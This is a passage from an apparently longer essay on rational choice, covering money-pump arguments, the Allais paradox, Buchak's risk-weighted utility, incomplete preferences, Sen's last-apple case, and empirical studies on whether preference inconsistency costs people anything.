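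### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson begins with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered someone a job as a full professor, but there are two other contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Job | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The new professor prefers A to B, and B to C, because a higher rank is worth a $500 pay cut. But the professor prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean makes three offers:

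1. The professor holds A but prefers C, and pays the dean $20 to swap.
2. The professor now holds C but prefers B, and pays another $20.
3. The professor now holds B but prefers A, and pays another $20.

The professor has contract A again but has lost $60, and the dean can now offer the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to a person but together leave them worse off by their own preferences.

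People can have reasons that seem sensible for such preferences. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes the sweeter cup better. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

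Groups can also prefer things in a circle even when none of their members do. Suppose a third of a committee ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the members prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A committee that always followed the majority could vote to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, and end up with the plan it started with.

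Circular preferences can harm a person even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Steve Omohundro, in an example Yudkowsky repeats, imagines someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a man is attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each turn makes the shock imperceptibly stronger and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back. Every turn seems worth it. At the end he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all up to be back at 0. Quinn's case is often used to argue that such preferences can be reasonable, since it is hard to say which turn the man should have refused.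 But it also supports the argument from effectiveness, because following his preference about each turn leaves him worse off than he would be if he chose a stopping point in advance and kept to it.

### Seeing the trades coming

The professor lost $60 partly by taking each offer as it came. Suppose instead that the professor knows all three offers in advance. For simplicity, suppose also that the first two swaps are free and the last, from B back to A, costs $20.

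The professor can then work backwards from the last offer. Anyone holding B at that point would pay $20 for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and $20 less. The professor prefers C to that, so would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, the professor accepts C at the first offer, stops there and pays nothing, so the pump fails.

But the dean can change the order of the offers. The professor again starts with A, and the dean explains the whole plan:

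1. The professor can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. A professor who refuses can swap A for B for free, and the dean will then stop.
3. A professor who refuses again can swap A for C for free. Anyone who turns this down too keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third offer the professor would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $20. The professor prefers A to B even at that price, and pays. Looking ahead has led the professor to pay for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

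In an earlier redesign, the dean repeated any offer the professor refused. That version worked only if professors who had already made one irrational choice still trusted themselves to choose rationally afterwards, and it isn't clear why they should. In the new version, the professor pays at the start and the game ends, so Gustafsson doesn't need that assumption. He also describes a longer version in which the professor pays more than $1 million.

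Gustafsson accepts that paying the $20 may be rational given the professor's preferences. The professor can't make themselves turn down C later, so paying is the best they can do. But he criticizes the preferences themselves, since they are the reason the professor can't count on keeping A.

A harder objection is that paying $20 for something one already had may feel humiliating. If that makes "A for $20 when I could have kept it for free" worse than B, the professor would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that if people could always distinguish outcomes in this way, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them.

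That rule doesn't fit well with the two-part account, because it depends on a judgment about what it is rational to care about. A follower of Hume would do better to ask whether the professor minds the humiliation. Some people would mind it, and this pump wouldn't work on them. But describing the outcome differently isn't enough to make the objection work, since most people who pay a needless $20 mind losing the money much more than they mind how they lost it.

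The professor could also resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that. This would work, but it would mean keeping A at the third offer while preferring C. A professor who can do this has stopped acting on one of the three preferences, which is roughly what one should do if the argument is right. The next section discusses whether people in real life often lose much through inconsistency.

### Allais's choices

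The most famous challenge to the axioms concerns independence. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that most people answer in a way that no set of utilities can fit. In one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the prizes are $1 million and $5 million. It is easiest to picture the choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
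|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people take the safer option in the first choice, since it guarantees $1 million. In the second choice they will probably win nothing with either option, and most take the riskier one, a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million.

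But the two choices differ only in the last column, and within each choice, both options have the same prize in that column. By independence, that prize shouldn't affect which option a person prefers, so they should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

The arithmetic gives the same result. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. A person who takes the safer option in the first choice must have

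1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x < 1.1

and a person who takes the riskier option in the second must have

0.1x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

No number is both below and above 1.1. Expected utility theorists don't claim to know how much better $5 million is than $1 million. Someone can consistently take the safer option both times if they think the extra $4 million would hardly improve their life, or the riskier option both times if they think it would help a lot.

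Yudkowsky argues that a person can lose money by preferring $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, while also preferring a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand has a 50% chance of ending the game with no prize.

Suppose a switch, initially set to $1 million, determines which prize the person is playing for. Before the toss, they prefer the 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the game continues after the toss, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back. They have spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the game ends at the toss, they have spent one cent for nothing. Either way, they would have more money if they had left the switch alone.

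### A defense of the common pattern

Some people defend the usual answers by arguing that regret makes winning nothing feel worse to someone who could have had $1 million for certain, so "nothing" is a different outcome in each choice. This can make a person's answers consistent if they would feel that way. Yudkowsky allows that people may value the feeling of certainty, but he thinks a minute of comfort is a poor reason to give up a good chance of winning millions of dollars or saving lives. Regret also can't explain why someone would give the same answers if all the money went to a charity and they would never learn how much it received.

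The philosopher Lara Buchak has a defense that doesn't rely on feelings. She thinks that how much people value the outcomes and how likely they think each one is don't determine how much weight they should give the worst one. Suppose one person can't drink more than one cup of coffee, while a second person enjoys another cup as much as the first. Both might prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none, the first person because they have no use for another cup, and the second because they care more about being sure of one cup than about getting two. Expected utility theory can represent the second person's caution only by treating another cup as worth less to them than the first, which isn't true.

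Buchak's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts with the value of an option's worst possible outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of that chance, so an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.25, while a guaranteed improvement still counts in full.

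Suppose this person gives $5 million a utility of 2, with $1 million at 1 and nothing at 0. In the riskier option of Allais's first choice, there is a 99% chance of winning at least $1 million and a 10% chance of going on to win $5 million. The four options score:

| | Calculation | Buchak's score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
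| Second choice, safer option | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Under expected utility, this person should take the riskier option both times. Under Buchak's score, they should take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as most people do. This person cares more about avoiding the worst result than an expected utility maximizer does, but hasn't misjudged the odds or forgotten what they want.

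This is a serious defense, but Buchak's cautious person can still be money-pumped. Suppose they hold the safer option in the first choice, which guarantees $1 million. Before they learn the exact ticket, they will find out whether it is one of the first 11. If it is, they may swap their $1 million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At that point the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and $1 million scores only 1, so they will swap. But at the start, planning to swap is the same as taking the riskier option, which they like less than a guaranteed $1 million. They would therefore pay, say, $100 to have the offer of a swap withdrawn, even though they could have kept the full $1 million by declining it.

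The cautious person needs protection from their own later choice, even though their attitudes to money and risk stay the same throughout. Ulysses also protected himself from a later choice, by having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. Most people think he was wise to do this despite the discomfort, but he expected the song to change what he wanted.

The argument from effectiveness is nevertheless weaker here than it was against the professor. The cautious person loses $100 only if they will have a chance to change their mind partway through the draw. If they choose once and then wait for the result, they get the option they like best and pay nothing for their caution. The professor's preferences, however, are a problem even in a single choice. If the dean offered the professor any one of the three contracts for free, the professor would still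 prefer one of the remaining contracts to the one they took.

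## How far consistency can be demanded

People have good reason to question the completeness axiom as well as independence. Completeness may be even harder to accept, because it doesn't allow for any options that a person can't rank.

### Jobs that Nora can't rank

Suppose Nora has a contract to teach in her home town and could swap it for a research job abroad. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither. Adding a $100 bonus to either job wouldn't make her prefer it, as it should if she were exactly indifferent, so she doesn't seem to regard the jobs as equally good.

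This is an example of the "small improvement argument" against completeness. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument assumes transitivity. Someone who is sure of completeness can instead conclude that Nora is indifferent between research and teaching, with or without the bonus, and that her preferences aren't transitive.

Either way, she can still choose sensibly. If she is offered research, teaching, or teaching with a bonus, she can take research or teaching with the bonus, because she prefers no other option to either. According to *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025), arguments of this type need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

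Nora may still be open to exploitation. Suppose a broker makes two offers:

1. She can swap the teaching job for the research job for free.
2. She can then swap the research job for the teaching job for a fee of $100.

She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both. She would then have the job she started with and $100 less.

Unlike the professor with circular preferences, Nora can avoid this without acting against any of her preferences. She only needs to follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down, so once she has given up the teaching job, she won't pay $100 to get it back.

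The rule never forces her to take the option she likes less, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she thinks ahead. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. If Z were worse than Y, both options would be worse than X, and she would have kept X if she had thought ahead. If she didn't know what offers were coming, she might lose money, but so might someone who can rank everything.

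Defenders of completeness reply that a person with no preference between two options won't object to a swap in either direction, so an exploiter can use such swaps to complete a circle of trades. They also ask what a person like Nora would do that is neither self-defeating nor the same as what someone with complete preferences would do. Being unable to lose by her own preferences doesn't show that she is rational, since the same is true of a rock, which has no preferences.

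Nora's rule answers both points. She does object to the second swap, and her choices depend on her history. If she had never held the free teaching contract, she might well choose teaching with a $100 fee over research, but she won't after giving that contract up. No ranking of the jobs and fees alone would produce both choices.

A better reply is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in her preferences. Each time she turns something down, she comes to act as if she had preferences between more pairs of options. But she may never close all the gaps.

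Chance creates a further difficulty. Suppose a coin toss will decide which choice Nora faces:

| | Free option | Option with a $100 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Research | Teaching |
| Tails | Teaching | Research |

If she waits for the toss and then picks whichever job appeals to her, she might pay the fee however the coin lands. Taking the free option either way would give her the same chance of each job and save $100. Her rule doesn't help, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. To avoid this risk, she needs to choose a plan before the toss, whereas someone with complete and consistent preferences could safely decide afterwards.

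Giving up completeness also makes it harder to keep other plausible principles. Theorists often describe a person like Nora with several utility functions and count one option as better than another only if all of them agree. Suppose she judges jobs by security and by interest, and can't say how much each matters:

| | Security | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 10 | 0 |
| Research | 0 | 10 |
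| Office job | 4 | 4 |

She can't rank the office job against teaching or research. But a coin toss between teaching and research has an expected utility of 5 on both scales, so she should prefer the toss to the office job. This is odd, because whichever job she gets, she won't prefer it to the office job. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends a principle that forbids such preferences. It proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, so a person who gives up completeness must also give up either the principle or independence.

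### Paying as a precaution

Gustafsson agrees that the broker's two offers don't force Nora to pay, so he designs a longer series. Applied to Nora, who again starts with the teaching job, it goes like this:

1. She can pay $100 to keep the teaching job, and the broker will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $200 to keep it, and the broker will then stop.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the research job for free, and the broker will then stop.
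4. If she refuses a third time, she can pay $100 to swap it for the research job. If she turns this down too, she keeps the teaching job and pays nothing.

Working backwards, she sees that she might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she has no preference. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the research job with a fee, and can't lead to anything she prefers to having that job for free, so she would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between teaching with a $200 fee and research for free, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $200 for the teaching job instead of $100, with no chance of anything she likes better, so she accepts it and pays $100 for a job she could have kept for free.

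The argument assumes that people should avoid a situation where they might choose something worse and couldn't get anything they prefer. But Nora will make the choices herself, and she can decide to refuse all four offers and do so without ever acting against a preference. The professor couldn't, because sticking to such a plan would have meant keeping one contract while preferring another.

Gustafsson replies that once an offer is gone, having turned it down gives Nora no more reason to choose one thing over another than money she has already spent. This may be true, but when she has no preference she must still choose somehow, and a rule that protects her from needless losses is better than a whim. Her way of choosing serves her values well, so the argument from effectiveness supports completeness much less than it supports the ban on circular preferences.

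Completeness is less demanding than it sounds, however. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. People therefore don't need an opinion about every pair in advance, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. This account covers pairs that Nora has never thought about, but not the two jobs, which she has compared at length without reaching a ranking.

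The dispute matters for other axioms too. Gustafsson recognizes in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are permissible. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C. If they choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, they end up with A and two cents less. But someone who foresees these trades will take A at the start to avoid losing the two cents.

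Some writers on AI have argued that sufficiently advanced machines will maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would lose things they value. This is a prediction about what such machines will be like, not a claim about what rationality requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish the prediction, since the theorem isn't about losses. If Nora's rule works for her, a very capable machine could use it too.

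### The last apple

A different objection is that consistency requires too little, because any behavior looks consistent if one describes the options finely enough. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) retells the best-known example, from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a dinner party receives a fruit basket with one apple left in it and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

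A guest who takes an apple from a basket of two, but declines the same apple when it is the only one, breaks a standard rule of consistency. Under this rule, someone who chooses an option from a larger set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. But nobody thinks the guest is irrational. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, at the person's aims, values or norms.

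The guest is easy to defend if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of two. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to him and the rudeness of taking the last one is worth −5. Taking the last apple is then worth −2, taking nothing is worth 0, and taking one of two apples is worth 3. He maximizes his utility by leaving the last apple and by taking one when there are two.

But anyone can use this defense. Three contracts make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a ranking of the contracts, and the other two are circular. With ten contracts there are 45 pairs, and only about one pattern in ten million fits a ranking, so requiring consistency normally rules out almost every pattern. But if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different outcomes, each outcome appears in only one choice. Every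 pattern is then consistent, so requiring consistency rules out nothing.

So there must be some limit on how finely we can describe outcomes. Gustafsson's rule for which outcomes to treat as the same, discussed in the previous section, would restore the demand for consistency, but followers of Hume won't accept it.

A better limit for the two-part account is to count a difference only if the person cares about it, and to look for evidence of this beyond the choice itself. Arkes and colleagues suggest that the guest may be following a rule of taking the last item only when everyone else has had one. We can test this by checking whether he takes the last apple once everyone else has had one. If he still refuses, we need another explanation.

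John Broome has a similar example. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him a coward. If he really minds being a coward, these preferences are consistent, and we can expect him to take other risks to avoid it. The professor with the three contracts has no such excuse unless there is some sign that he cares which other contracts the dean could have offered.

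Arkes and colleagues also describe a biological model in which an animal chooses where to look for food. When its energy reserves are within a certain range, it is most likely to survive if it chooses patch B over patch A, and C over B, but A over C. They conclude that an animal with transitive preferences would be worse off. But the animal has to feed again later, so a safe patch is useful as a fallback even when it feeds elsewhere. Its chance of survival when feeding at C therefore depends on whether the fallback is A or B. The example shows that we should describe the animal's options fully, not that survival requires real inconsistency.

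We could give Nora complete preferences in the same way, by treating "teaching with a fee, after turning it down for free" as a separate outcome. But unless she cares how she got the job, this only restates what she does.

### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

Even a substantive demand for consistency may not be worth meeting if nobody suffers from ignoring it. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of such harm. They found 107 articles on money pumps and similar arguments, but none showed a person who was repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences.

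They also reviewed 1,036 articles that mostly concerned preference reversals, which occur when people choose one option but put a higher price on another. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used these two bets in a classic experiment:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 chance of $4 | 1 in 36 chance of $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 chance of $16 | 25 in 36 chance of $1.50 | $3.85 |

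Many people would rather play the safer of two bets but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell them the riskier bet for $5, let them swap it for the safer one, and then buy the safer one back for $3, leaving them with no bet and $2 less than they started with.

Only four of the 1,036 articles tested whether people lose money in this way. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds of exploitation, and to less than 5% after nine. In another, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of the 54 participants after three rounds. In a third, exploitation reduced the average cost of each reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer.

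The four experiments support reading this evidence as a sign that inconsistency costs people money and that they stop when they notice, at least when someone exploits the inconsistency at once and the loss is obvious. They count against the other reading, that inconsistency rarely costs people much. By contrast, in an experiment that used real money but no exploitation, people were just as inconsistent after six rounds. The participants in the four experiments who changed also seem to have treated their earlier choices as mistakes, as we would expect from the argument from effectiveness. Gustafsson similarly holds that people who change their preferences to avoid paying in a money pump have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument.

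The 107 articles provide less evidence about whether inconsistency is harmful. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for harm isn't evidence that there is none. Researchers may have assumed the harm was too obvious to test, or may have had trouble publishing studies that found none. In addition, the search was for people who are repeatedly exploited, and inconsistency can do harm in other ways. For example, the health service in the previous section failed to save nine people, though no trader exploited it and its accounts showed no loss.

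One of the studies that Arkes and colleagues describe shows how the cost can fall on someone else. Judges and other legal professionals, along with advanced law students, read realistic files from rape cases in which the only evidence was a DNA match. Some read about the accuracy of the test in terms of probabilities, while others read how many people in every 100,000 would match by chance. The two versions were logically equivalent, but they led to different verdicts:

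| | Guilty verdicts, probabilities | Guilty verdicts, numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| 27 legal professionals | 45% | 32% |
| 127 law students | 55% | 33% |

The group of professionals was small, but the students showed the same pattern. If real courts behave this way, some defendants go to prison because of how an expert worded the evidence. The inconsistency doesn't harm the judge, so the judge gets no feedback that would correct it.

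In one study of more than 800 people and 72 problems, those who broke the rules of expected utility and of consistency over time earned more on average than those who followed them, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. This is evidence against using these rules to predict who will earn the most. But people can value other things, such as getting the money sooner, so higher earnings don't prove that the rule-breakers served their own values better.

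### Consistent and wrong

A person can be consistent and still do enormous harm. Arkes and colleagues distinguish coherence, which is how well someone's beliefs and choices fit together, from correspondence, which is how well they fit the world. Suppose a health minister is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent, since the probabilities add up to 100%. But South Africa's government under President Thabo Mbeki acted on a similar belief, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment led to about 330,000 deaths.

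Now suppose another minister gives 99.9% to the view that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the view that it doesn't. These beliefs are incoherent, because they add up to 100.9%, but they would have led to the right policy. The scoring rule from the first section, which adds up the squared distances from the truth, shows how much better they are. The third row repairs the second minister's beliefs by taking 0.45 percentage points off each:

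| Beliefs | HIV causes AIDS | HIV does not | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent but wrong | 1% | 99% | 1.9602 |
| Incoherent but nearly right | 99.9% | 1% | 0.0001010 |
| Repaired | 99.45% | 0.55% | 0.0000605 |

Making the beliefs coherent improves their accuracy score, and would have done so even if HIV had turned out not to cause AIDS. But the gain is tiny compared with the difference between the two ministers' scores, so coherence is not a substitute for evidence here.

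Coherence is also not always a good sign that someone is well informed. Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared coherence with accuracy for an important decision. In that study, 125 academics, almost all economists, answered questions about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is one small study of one subject, so the relationship may differ elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to judge people's knowledge by how well their opinions fit together.

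Arkes and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge choices by how well people's strategies suit their goals and surroundings, which is the "ecological rationality" discussed earlier. This largely fits the two-part account, in which methods are also judged by their results. The difference is that in the two-part account an inconsistency is a useful warning. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and a person can discover this without knowing which.

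Arkes and colleagues give some other examples that are less troubling. They say that conflicting goals can make consistency impossible, and mention an American doctor called Merenstein. He explained the risks and benefits of prostate screening to a patient, who declined it and later died of prostate cancer. After the family sued and Merenstein's residency program had to pay $1 million, he began recommending the test to every man, although he didn't think that was best for them. His goals conflicted, but like Dana with music and money, he could consistently give some weight to each.

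### Whether coherence matters in itself

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked what reason people have to be coherent as such, apart from their reasons for particular beliefs and intentions.

Suppose Tom believes that his train leaves at nine and also that it leaves at ten. The timetable lists nine, which gives him an excellent reason to give up the belief that it leaves at ten. If coherence gave him a further reason to drop one of the beliefs, that reason would count just as much in favor of dropping the true one, so it is hard to see what it would add.

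Kolodny doubted that there is any reason to be coherent as such. He explained why we nonetheless seem required to be coherent by appealing to the person's own point of view. If Tom thinks the evidence shows that the train leaves at nine, he will also think he has a reason to believe it. So when we call him irrational for not believing it, we are pointing to reasons he already thinks he has.

Other philosophers have tried to find a reason to be coherent. As mentioned earlier, Michael Bratman argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, which they can't do with plans that clash. Another answer is that having beliefs and intentions at all requires some coherence. If Tom said that the train left at nine and at ten, and saw nothing odd about this, we would wonder whether he believed either. This seems right, but it shows only that people must be fairly coherent to have beliefs.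 It doesn't give Tom a reason to fix one mistake among thousands of sensible beliefs.

Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that when someone's attitudes clash, at least one of them always lacks enough support from the available reasons. Tom's mistake fits this well, but conflicting plans are harder to explain this way. Suppose two restaurants are equally good, and a woman absent-mindedly intends to eat at both at eight o'clock. She seems to have as much reason for one plan as for the other. Kiesewetter can reply that once she knows she can't carry out both plans, she no longer has enough reason to hold both. But then the problem with her plans depends on how they fit together, which is close to what Kolodny was asking about.

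On the two-part account, the answer is simpler. Coherence is useful because it helps people form accurate beliefs and get what they want. Someone who notices when their plans clash, for example, is less likely to leave a friend waiting at the wrong restaurant. Kolodny could reply that this gives people a reason to make a habit of coherence, but not to be coherent in every case. If someone offered the woman $1 million to keep intending to eat at both restaurants, and she could manage it, she would have an excellent reason to stay incoherent.

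It seems best to accept this reply. If coherence matters because it helps people form accurate beliefs and achieve their values, it doesn't have to matter when it affects neither. Gustafsson would disagree, since he holds that a person's rationality can't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. His view makes sense as a standard for flawless preferences, but it doesn't tell a person with limited time how hard to work at removing the flaws.

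### Deciding what to change

Someone who wants to remove an inconsistency still has to decide what to change. In Parfit's example, a man helps only the flood victims within a mile of his home. He could remove this arbitrary line by also giving to those further away or by giving to nobody. Either would make him more consistent, but giving to nobody would leave more people without help.

A person can test beliefs by looking for more evidence, as Tom can check the timetable. Terminal values have no such outside check, so people have to rely on the facts and on the rest of what they care about. It makes sense to check the facts first, because many preferences are instrumental. Suppose the professor prefers the lowest-ranked job to the highest only because he thinks he needs the extra $1,000 for rent. If he learns that the university provides free housing, he may lose that preference, and his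 preferences would then no longer be circular.

If the facts don't settle the matter, he can compare how strong his preferences are. Suppose he would pay up to $300 to be a full professor instead of an associate professor, up to $200 to be an associate instead of an assistant professor, and up to $50 to be an assistant instead of a full professor. The first two amounts suggest that he values being a full professor $500 more than being an assistant professor, so reversing the $50 preference seems to sacrifice the least.

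But the strongest preferences aren't always the ones to keep. Each step up in rank costs him $500 in salary, and he may have thought that too little to worry about until he compared the top and bottom jobs directly and noticed he would be giving up $1,000. If so, the weaker preference may be the one he has thought about most carefully. He could imagine a year in each job, including what he would have to do without on the lower salary, and see which of the three preferences he still has.

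Nobody can check everything they believe and want for consistency. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to check. At one second a pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days (they mistakenly say more than six years). Checking pairs wouldn't be enough either, because three attitudes can be inconsistent even when any two of them are consistent, as with the professor's three preferences. At the same rate, checking every group of three beliefs would take more than 140 years without a break.

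People have to decide which inconsistencies are worth looking for. The ones most worth finding are in choices that people make repeatedly, where a lot is at stake and nobody will point out the loss. For example, a health service that sets a new budget every year should compare what it pays to save a life in each of its programs. Someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings can usually order one without resolving the inconsistency.
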